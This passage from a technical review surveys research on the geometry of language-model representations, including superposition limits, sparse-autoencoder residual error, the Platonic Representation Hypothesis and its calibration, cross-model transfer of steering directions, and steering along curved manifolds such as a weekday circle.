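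Doubling the width allows only about 1.4 times as many active features under the stricter worst-case bound of Garg and colleagues. They also show that a similar limit applies even if a probe only has to detect a feature, not measure its strength. Neither calculation predicts whether a trained model will have less interference, since both take the number of features as given.

A model with more weights also isn't necessarily wider. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 23 times as many weights as Llama-3.3-70B, but each of its four residual streams is narrower, at 7,168 dimensions. The typical cosine between random directions in one stream is 0.012, slightly higher than in the Llama model. If a feature can spread across all four streams, the relevant width is 28,672 and the typical cosine falls to 0.006. Whether theory predicts cleaner geometry in the larger model therefore depends on how features are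 spread across its streams.

### How much of the space a model uses

The figures in the table apply to directions spread over the whole space, but activations often vary mainly within a small part of it. The activations for Ying and colleagues' statements had an effective dimension below 100, out of 8,192. Two random directions within 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, compared with 0.011 in all 8,192.

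This affects whether the cosine of 0.31 in Qwen-2.5-7B is strong or weak evidence of a shared direction. That cosine is about 19 times the typical value if directions use the model's full width of 3,584 dimensions, but only about three times if they are confined to 100 dimensions.

Intrinsic dimension is another measure of the space that activations occupy. It counts the independent ways a point can move without leaving that space. A helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. It was 1 to 3% of the width in all six, and it changed across the layers in a similar pattern, which Mabrok calls an hourglass.

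If the surface's dimension stayed at a constant share of the width, it would increase as models got wider, so larger models would not necessarily be simpler. In the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, 1 to 3% is about 8 to 23 dimensions. At a width of 8,192, it would be 82 to 246. Ying and colleagues' figure can't confirm this estimate, because it describes how the variance of short true and false statements is spread over flat directions, not the local dimension of a surface.

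The surface could still become smoother as models grow. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger Pythia models are more likely to settle into a low-curvature state, but "larger" here means models such as the one with 1 billion weights.

### How outlier coordinates affect comparisons

Extreme coordinates, such as those that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, distort cosines by an amount that depends on the model's width. Suppose two vectors share one coordinate of size $s$, while their other coordinates are unrelated and have a typical size of 1. Their cosine is then about

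$$\frac{s^2}{d-1+s^2} .$$

With $s$ = 20, that is 0.34 at a width of 768, 0.09 at 4,096 and 0.05 at 8,192. Someone comparing these three models could conclude that larger models separate unrelated inputs better, even though the models differ only in width.

The distortion remains in the widest model, where a cosine of 0.05 is still more than four times the typical cosine between random directions. If outliers grow faster than the square root of the width, the distortion gets worse with size. Subtracting the average activation doesn't remove a coordinate that is extreme for only some inputs.

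### A spiral in a 70B model

Larger models also don't straighten every shape. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, found evidence of a spiral for the chemical elements in Llama-3.1-70B. One version of it has the coordinates

$$\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi g}{18},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi g}{18},\ r\Big),$$

where $r$ is the atomic number and $g$ is the element's group, its column in the periodic table. Sodium and potassium are both in group 1, so they are at 20 degrees, at heights 11 and 19. Neon, in group 18, is at 360 degrees, just before sodium.

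To test this shape, they reduced the activations at layer 20 to 30 dimensions and fitted a linear map between these and the spiral, using 49 of the first 50 elements. They then used the left-out element's position on the spiral to calculate an activation vector, which they inserted into a prompt asking for an atomic number. More than 70% of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct number, compared with about 10% for random guesses from 1 to 50. Results were poor when they shuffled the atomic numbers or the angles, or when they used a prompt about ordinary numbers.

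This is a counterexample to the idea that every concept becomes a single direction in a model with 70 billion weights. But like the weekday circle, it fits the broader version of the linear hypothesis, which allows features with several dimensions.

The experiment doesn't show whether the spiral gets cleaner or messier as models grow. *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, compares model sizes in a different test. When the prompt was a question, so that the next word was likely to be something like "The", the late layers lost information about an element's group. Larger models lost less of this information, whatever its shape.

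### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder always leaves some of the activation unexplained. A larger dictionary should eventually find the unexplained part if it consists of rare features, but won't help if that part isn't a sum of a few directions.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the autoencoder's error from the original activation $h$, which gives

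$$h=\text{reconstruction}+Bh+\text{remainder}.$$

The matrix accounted for 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, larger dictionaries reduced the total error, but the part of the error that the matrix did not account for stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active directions per token stayed the same. For example, a larger dictionary might cut the total error from 20% to 14% of the variance while that part stayed at 10%.

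Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part contains features that the dictionary has not yet learned, while the remainder contains fewer. When they trained a new autoencoder on the remainder, it reconstructed its input less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. Both parts of the error damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

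Choosing the strengths more carefully reduced the remainder slightly, and using reconstructions from earlier layers reduced it more, so some of it comes from the method. The result therefore doesn't prove that the remainder is curved or otherwise nonlinear. The experiment also enlarged the dictionary, not the model. Two Gemma models showed the same pattern, but two are too few to show how the remainder changes with model size.

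Some researchers suspect that concepts correspond to regions instead of directions. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) mentions work by Shafran and others that models concepts as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept at the last layer as the region where one token gets the highest score. A flat boundary can always separate two such regions, but it can't always separate two categories made up of several regions. If the regions for "cat", "car" and "dog" lie in that order along a line, no single threshold separates the animals from the car.

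A second dimension can solve this if the three regions sit at the corners of a triangle, so extra width could make more categories linearly separable. But extra width doesn't guarantee separability when the vocabulary has far more tokens than the model has dimensions, as it usually does.

### How large the tested models are

Commercial models contain interpretable directions. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Lee and colleagues list directions for security vulnerabilities in code, gender bias, sycophancy and deception, besides the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But this result covers only one model, whose size Anthropic has not published, so we can't tell from it whether the directions are cleaner than in a smaller model. The same limitation applies to the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

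The lack of a result also doesn't prove that a structure is absent. Bao and colleagues found no truth probe that carried over to negated statements at the layer they chose in LLaMA-2 7B. The studies of weekday circles described earlier tested models only up to 8 billion weights, so they provide no evidence about larger ones. Engels and colleagues cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which the dictionary was more likely to learn concepts that occurred more often, so a concept missing from the dictionary may be rare rather than absent from the model.

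The largest model of published size in these studies has 72 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 22 times as many. Wu and Wei's formula would give it a truth-probe error of about 0.03, but they tested their formulas only by predicting the error for the next larger model in the same family. Those predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error 72% of the time, and being off by 0.02 would be a large miss when the predicted error is only 0.03.

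The table gives the largest model in these studies for each claim. "None" in the third column means the evidence cannot show a trend with size.

| Claim | Largest model | Sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes read truth with less error in larger models | Qwen2.5-72B | Seven, from 0.5B | Supported |
| Truth probes carry over to negated statements | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 7B to 70B | All six topics at 70B, none at 7B |
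| Truth is a single direction | Llama-3.3-70B | 8B and 70B, for sycophantic lies only | Not supported; several directions work |
| Single directions stand for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet, size unpublished | None | Supported |
| Word pairs for the same concept are parallel | LLaMA-2 7B | None | Supported for most concepts tested |
| Days of the week form a circle | Llama-3.1-8B | None | Supported |
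| Character counts form a curve | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | None | Supported |
| Chemical elements form a spiral | Llama-3.1-70B | None | Supported |
| Larger dictionaries leave a constant remainder | Gemma 2 9B | 2B and 9B | Supported in middle layers |
| Intrinsic dimension is 1 to 3% of the width | 1.5B | Six models, from 124M | Supported |

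## Whether larger models converge on the same geometry

If models came to share a geometry as they grew, researchers could predict where to find a direction from a small open model in one with a trillion weights, which would make the direction much more useful. The debate about whether models converge this way began with comparisons between language models and image models, and most of the evidence still concerns such pairs.

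### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared 78 image models by neighbour overlap on photographs of places. Models that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models differed more from one another.

The researchers then took 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. An image model processed the images, a language model processed the captions, and the researchers counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. They reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the image models more closely. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance at a single pair of layers.

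"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" concludes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows. The paper compares images and captions to those shadows. It expects larger models to converge because they can get closer to the best solution and because training favours simple solutions. It also relies on the contravariance idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

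Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised learner that has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. After enough training, the inner products of its vectors satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c .$$

For example, if two events would coincide 1% of the time by chance but coincide 2% of the time, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.69. If every event had exactly one photograph and one caption, any two photographs would coincide as often as their captions. A learner trained on the photographs and one trained on the captions would then learn the same inner products, up to a constant, and the same distances.

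Real images and captions don't match one-to-one, as the researchers acknowledge. A caption can't convey what a solar eclipse looks like, and it's hard to photograph a belief in free speech. In addition, the theory predicts equal distances, but the experiment measured shared neighbours, which is a much weaker form of agreement.

### How width and depth raise scores by chance

The original study also reported a weaker upward trend in CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA can rise with a model's width even if the two networks being compared have nothing in common.

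Suppose two unrelated networks process the same $n$ inputs, and each coordinate has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with any other coordinate. After centring, the measured covariance between coordinate $a$ of one network and coordinate $b$ of the other is

$$C_{ab}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ia}\,y_{ib}.$$

The true covariance is zero, but in a finite sample the measured value misses zero by a random amount, whose average square is $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_xd_y$ pairs of coordinates, so

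$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

This is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant that cancels. The denominator grows more slowly with width at first. If both networks have width $d$ and normally distributed activations, the chance score is about $d/(n+d)$. With $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, this formula gives the following values.

| Width of both networks | CKA by chance | Overlap of ten neighbours by chance |
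|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 7,168 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Unrelated inputs become nearly perpendicular in a very wide space. The similarity tables of any two very wide networks therefore look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else.

Real activations vary mostly within a small part of the space, which lowers the chance score. Shi and colleagues give its exact average over random re-pairings of the inputs,

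$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1},$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two sets of activations. If both are 100, the chance score is about 0.10, whatever the width.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. Two random sets of $k$ inputs drawn from the other $n-1$ share $k^2/(n-1)$ members on average, so the expected overlap, as a fraction of $k$, is $k/(n-1)$. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, and it does not depend on width or effective dimension.

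Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because they have more layers to compare. A 32-layer language model and a 24-layer image model have 768 pairs of layers, and researchers often report only the highest score. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

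### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image has a random partner. They apply the same shuffle at every layer, take the highest score over all layer pairs, and repeat this many times. The threshold $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

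A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the original 1,024 images and captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, expressed as a similarity, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises close pairs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models placed the same items near each other but at different distances.

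Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis and doesn't contradict it. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and a calibrated trend can be weak because the correction suits the comparison poorly. Shi and colleagues later investigated that possibility.

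### Neighbours in larger test sets

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two photographs of cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in both models because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a car's nearest neighbour might be a different car in the same pose in an image model, but the same make of car in another pose in a language model.

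*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested for convergence by comparing items' nearest neighbours in larger collections. For one image model and one language model with 3 billion weights, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That was still above the overlap expected by chance, which is less than a millionth. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection's size.

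Whether better language models matched the image model more closely also depended on how many neighbours were compared. With a million items, they no longer did on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi and colleagues point out that part of this collapse occurs because the test becomes much stricter as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but only the closest 0.00007% of 15 million. When they enlarged a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between language and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

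The collapse is still meaningful, because identical geometries would match at every scale. In the same experiment, pairs of 410-million-weight Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds kept almost all their overlap. Pairs of image models lost some, and language–image pairs lost much more. In Koepke and colleagues' larger collections, pairs of models of the same kind still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62.

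Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. They tested 55 language models. Some were recent models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest in the 2024 study, on at least one benchmark. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, and their alignment with the image model seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense. They kept the image models fixed, so they could not rule out that alignment would rise again if both the language models and the image models improved.

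### Which inputs are related and how far apart they are

The Aristotelian hypothesis contrasts local neighbourhoods with global geometry, but the measures behind it also differ because CKA depends on distances and neighbour overlap does not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these two differences by testing local and global relations, each with and without distances.

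The researchers compared global relations using minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the smallest possible total length. For inputs at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 5 and 5 to 6. The more links two models' trees share, the more closely their global relations match.

On the same 204 language–image pairs, tree overlap generally rose with model size after calibration, as neighbour overlap did. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. The researchers then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the two models agreed on its length,

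$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{t}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the rescaled lengths in the two models. A smaller $t$ makes the test stricter.

| $t$ | Weight of a link 20% longer in one model | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | about 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores fall partly because a smaller $t$ can only lower the weights. Their rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative. The researchers conclude that relations converge at both scales and that distances converge much less.

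The evidence for global relations is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If one were missing, replacing a longer link with it would shorten the tree. In the example above, two of the three links join nearest neighbours, and only the link from 1 to 5 adds wider structure. In the language–image pairs, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but there is no established trend with model size.

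### A trend that calibration reversed

Shi and colleagues order measures of geometric similarity by strength. In their ordering, agreement on neighbour sets doesn't imply agreement on spanning trees, or vice versa. The Platonic hypothesis is that models converge on the same distances between inputs. Equal distances are the strongest form of similarity in the ordering, but the main evidence for the hypothesis comes from some of the weakest measures.

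They also found a problem with the evidence against global convergence. Calibration subtracts roughly the highest chance score among all layer pairs. For CKA, that score depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be those where the models match best.

Suppose a small model has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a raw CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.45. The larger model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score, at 0.18 compared with 0.29 for the small model.

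Something similar happened in real model families. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with the image models. A value of 1 means the highest CKA always rises with size.

| Family | Sizes | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
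| LLaMA-1 | 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |

In Pythia, raw CKA grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained after calibration. In the other families, the chance score grew at least as fast as raw CKA. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

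It is a reason to doubt the negative result, but not strong evidence for the positive one. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so any given order would occur by chance one time in six. The fixed-layer trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. The original method limits extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With scaling alone, the mid-depth trends in BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

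### Why distances might differ when relations agree

One possible explanation is that different training objectives turn the same relations into different distances. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in an idealised model with two kinds of contrastive learner, both of which learn which observations go together. If the first learner places two inputs at a squared distance $D$, the second places them at

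$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is now a constant of the first learner's objective. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the second distance is no longer twice the first. More data doesn't remove the difference.

For real language and image models, Shi and colleagues fitted the best single increasing curve from one model's distances to the other's. The curve explained almost none of the mismatch that a straight line had left, so the models also differ in which pairs are further apart.

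The training procedure can also matter more than the amount of data. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size agreed closely on distances. With it, they agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples on. This supports the idea that weight decay can determine a geometry that the task leaves open, at least in a very simple network.

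### Language models compared with one another

Comparison with image models is a hard test, and comparison between language models matters more for finding a feature in a larger language model. Language models also match one another much more closely than they match image models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog. The models ranked the similarities between captions almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 across model families.

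Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for a trend with size in 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion weights. They compared directions by their effect on the output. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged over many texts how a small change in the activations alters the final activations, which gives a matrix $J_\ell$. If $u_t$ is the output vector for token $t$, then

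$$v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

is the direction at that layer that raises the token's score most, on average, for a small step of a given length.

They then compared how each model arranges these directions for 1,456 common words. They used a version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal of the similarity table, so unrelated arrangements score zero on average. Between models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers. With shuffled words, it was 0.002. The output vectors alone scored 0.64, so the layers in between add to the agreement.

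These models share much of their geometry, but agreement in the late layers rose with size only up to about 1 billion weights and then levelled off. The study uses distances as well as neighbours and avoids the chance effect of width, so it is better evidence about language models than the language–image trends.

Picozzi found that models agree more closely in their output distributions than in their activations. This is partly unavoidable, because models that predict the same text well must have similar outputs. An experiment with artificial languages also suggests that the agreement comes from the data. Transformers and two kinds of recurrent network learned pairs of languages with equal word frequencies but different rules. The output geometry changed with the language but hardly changed with the architecture.

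*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed about what models are converging on, and that representations depend on the inputs as well as the model. Models trained on similar text could share a geometry because they learn the same word statistics, without converging on anything beyond the text.

The best-supported convergence between language and image models is in which inputs they place close together, measured over neighbourhoods of about 1% of the inputs. This evidence covers models of up to roughly 70 billion weights, with signs that the convergence levels off in stronger models. The evidence on distances between inputs is unsettled. Language models resemble one another in both neighbourhoods and distances, but their agreement on word directions stops rising at about 1 billion weights and is untested above 32 billion.

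### Carrying a direction or a curve to another model

Even if two models have the same geometry, their coordinates differ, so researchers need a map between the two coordinate systems to compare them. Under the conditions described earlier, two softmax models with identical outputs must have linearly related final activations. But the linear map can stretch the space and change its angles, so identical outputs don't guarantee the same geometry.

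In practice, a rotation can transfer steering directions between models almost as well as an unrestricted linear map. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the directions for 6,000 words in pairs of language models with up to about 13 billion weights. They then rotated the directions for 300 other words from one model into the other and used them for steering. The rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of directions transferred by an unrestricted linear map. This figure doesn't measure how well the rotated directions steer compared with the receiving model's own directions.

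The method also worked between text and images. The researchers took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. Adding the rotated direction to the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images changed its answer about a photograph of a dog from "dog" to "elephant". Qwen3-VL had been trained on images paired with text, but rotated directions also steered image classifiers that had never processed text.

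This is compatible with the poor match between text and images in fine detail, because telling an elephant from a dog requires only the broad categories that both kinds of model share. A direction that distinguishes two similar breeds might not transfer as well.

A probe trained on one model can also work on others. Picozzi trained a linear probe to sort texts into eight categories of meaning in one model, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 72% when it was tested on the model it was trained on and 12.5% by chance. Accuracy on the other models rose to 70% when the probe used only the geometry that all the models shared, and fell below chance when it used only what was particular to each model.

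Other researchers translate whole embedding spaces. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes work by Luca Moschella and others, who replaced each vector with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs. These lists mean the same thing in every model, and they let an encoder trained on English work with a decoder trained on French. Koepke and colleagues mention a method by Rishi Jha and others that needs no matched examples. It is trained to translate vectors into another model's space and back to where they started. Koepke and colleagues object that such successes come from restricted settings. One study they cite used image collections with only 100 categories.

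A curve is harder to match between models than a direction because its shape can change. A linear map that stretches the space keeps the weekdays in order around their loop but can change the angles between them. If two models share only which points are neighbours, even a smooth loop might bend into another shape, although Sunday would still be next to Monday. Researchers looking for the weekday circle in a larger model therefore have more reason to expect the same order than the same angles.

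Researchers would also need activations from both models for the same inputs, and would need to test the transferred shape by intervening on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 50 times as many weights as the largest model in Murphy and Brostow's comparison. It also has four residual streams, so researchers would have to choose among them.

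## Whether models use the geometry that researchers find, and whether it stays put

Researchers who carry a direction or curve over to another model still have to test whether that model uses it, because a pattern may be present in the activations without affecting the output. The residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers add unless a later layer cancels it, so information can stay readable long after the last layer that used it. The model may never use some information. For example, a model that reads "the woman next to the counter" can represent the subject's gender, but English verbs don't depend on gender, so this doesn't help predict whether the next word is "is" or "are".

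Researchers can test whether a model uses a geometric pattern by deleting it, which shows whether the model needs it, or by swapping in the pattern from another input, which shows whether that is enough to change the answer. The two tests can disagree. For example, if a model stores the same fact in two places and a later layer uses whichever copy is stronger, deleting one copy doesn't change the answer, but replacing it with a strong wrong value does. The pattern for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed both tests.

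Neither test provides much evidence about shape. An activation moved from Monday to Thursday ends up at the same point whether it goes around the circle or straight across it. To find out whether the circle matters, researchers have to look at the model's outputs along the way.

### Steering along a curve

Goodfire tried this on a small network that predicts the next frame of a simple video game, in which a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. The network encodes each frame as 64 numbers, and the encodings for different car positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an encoding along the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the frames became garbled, except where the line happened to cross another part of the curve. There, the car jumped to the position encoded at that point.

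Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, describe the same experiment and extend it to Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve $s(u)$ through the averages, where $u$ is the position along the curve. To get from $h_0$, at position $u_0$, to $h_1$, at position $u_1$, they inserted activations from one of two paths, with $t$ running from 0 to 1:

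$$\text{straight: } (1-t)h_0+t\,h_1,\qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)u_0+t\,u_1\big).$$

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes 0.22 from the centre, where it is not much closer to one day than to another. The curved path goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The model's answers differed correspondingly, with probability moving from each day to the next on the curved path but jumping between days that aren't neighbours on the straight one. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any single correct option near the midpoint of the straight path.

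The researchers measured how unusual the answers became by fitting a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and averaging each path's distance from it. The distance between distributions $p$ and $q$ is $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$. It is zero if they are identical and 0.51 if one gives two options 90% and 10% and the other reverses them. The table also shows how strongly distances between activations, measured along the first curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the second.

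| Task | Departure from ordinary outputs, curved path | Same, straight path | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curved path does better partly because of how the researchers built it. It runs through the model's own average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary answers are expected there. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers chose a path through ordinary output distributions and searched for activations that would produce it, within 32 of the dimensions along which the activations vary most. The activations they found lay closer to the curve than a straight path did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47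 against 0.24 for ages.

The video-game network is weaker evidence on this point. Distances along its curve also correlated at 0.99 with output distances, but the researchers calculated those "outputs" from how close each encoding was to the average encoding for each position. The correlation therefore compares the encodings with a function of themselves, and the independent evidence comes from the predicted frames.

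The method also worked on a shape that Llama could not have learned in training. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the nodes of a 5 by 5 grid and gave Llama the sequence of words from a long random walk on the grid. The model's activations formed a bent sheet with two coordinates. Moving along one coordinate changed the predicted row and left the column nearly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse.

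All these activations come from points where the model is about to produce the answer, and the researchers grouped them by answer. The results therefore show how the model represents an answer, not how it computes one. They are compatible with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the same model adds months by ordinary addition. Wurgaft and colleagues leave intermediate steps to later work, as well as concepts such as sycophancy, which have no known order along which to fit a curve.

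### When a fixed vector fails

Most steering adds one fixed vector instead of aiming for a chosen point on a curve. In one common method, contrastive activation addition, researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ in whether the answer shows some behaviour, and average the differences between their activations. This vector often works on average but has no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others.

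In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours and personality traits in the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, and found two geometric measures that predicted which would steer reliably. The first is directional agreement, the cosine between the final vector and the difference in activations for each pair of examples used to build it. The second is how well activations with and without the behaviour separate along the line between their averages.

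Averaging the differences between paired prompts can give the same steering vector whether or not those differences agree. For example, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average has a cosine of 0.98 with each difference in the first set but only 0.45 in the second, where averaging cancels most of what distinguishes the two prompts in a pair. In the extreme case of the circle of weekdays, the seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so averaging them gives no steering vector for "one day later".

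Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. This explanation is reasonable, but low agreement between the differences doesn't show that the representation is curved. Agreement would also be low if the model represented the behaviour weakly, or if the prompts mixed several behaviours under one label.

He also built vectors from seven styles of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This fits the result from Park and colleagues that a steering vector need not point in the concept's own direction, because many vectors can have a positive inner product with whatever the later layers use. A vector's success at steering is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction.

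### Training a model towards an ideal shape

If a model depends on a shape, making the shape more accurate might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), using the line-breaking task in Llama-3.1-8B. They first checked that this model also has a curve for the number of characters in the current line. At layer 5, the averages for counts from 1 to 150 formed something like a helix, with 97% of their variance in three dimensions. Deleting those dimensions made line breaks much less accurate, while deleting three random ones had almost no effect.

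They then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations towards an ideal helix, which places count $v$ at

$$\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi v}{T},\ \tfrac{v}{T}\Big)$$

after suitable rotation and scaling, with $T$ the number of characters per turn. If $\hat\mu_v$ is the average activation for count $v$ in these three dimensions and $\mu_v$ is its target, training minimised

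$$\frac1n\sum_v\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_v-\mu_v\rVert^2}{r_0^2}+\lambda\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}-\tau\Big)^2 .$$

The first term pulls the averages onto the helix, and $r_0^2$ is the variance of the original averages. The second term controls $\sigma$, the scatter of individual activations around their averages, relative to its original value $\sigma_0$. The formula does not include the model's predictions. For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of weights in the usual way, to predict the line breaks. Both kinds of training used lines of up to 150 characters, and the tests used lines of up to 300.

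| Version of the model | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |

Training on the helix alone removed nearly half the error. Once the text contained at least five earlier lines to imitate, the two trained versions were within about 0.4 characters of each other. This is good evidence that the helix is connected to the computation, since there is no obvious reason why training on an unrelated pattern would improve line breaks. But the training was still supervised, because the target supplied the correct count at every token, which is most of the information needed to break a line.

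The researchers then copied only the three helix dimensions of the improved activations from either trained model into the original, which reduced the error from 13.5 to just 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activations, or activations from later layers, recovered much more of the gain. So the improvement also depended on something training had changed outside the three helix dimensions, and a tidier helix was not its main source. The last column of the table supports this, because the version with the fewest errors had a helix only slightly better than the original's.

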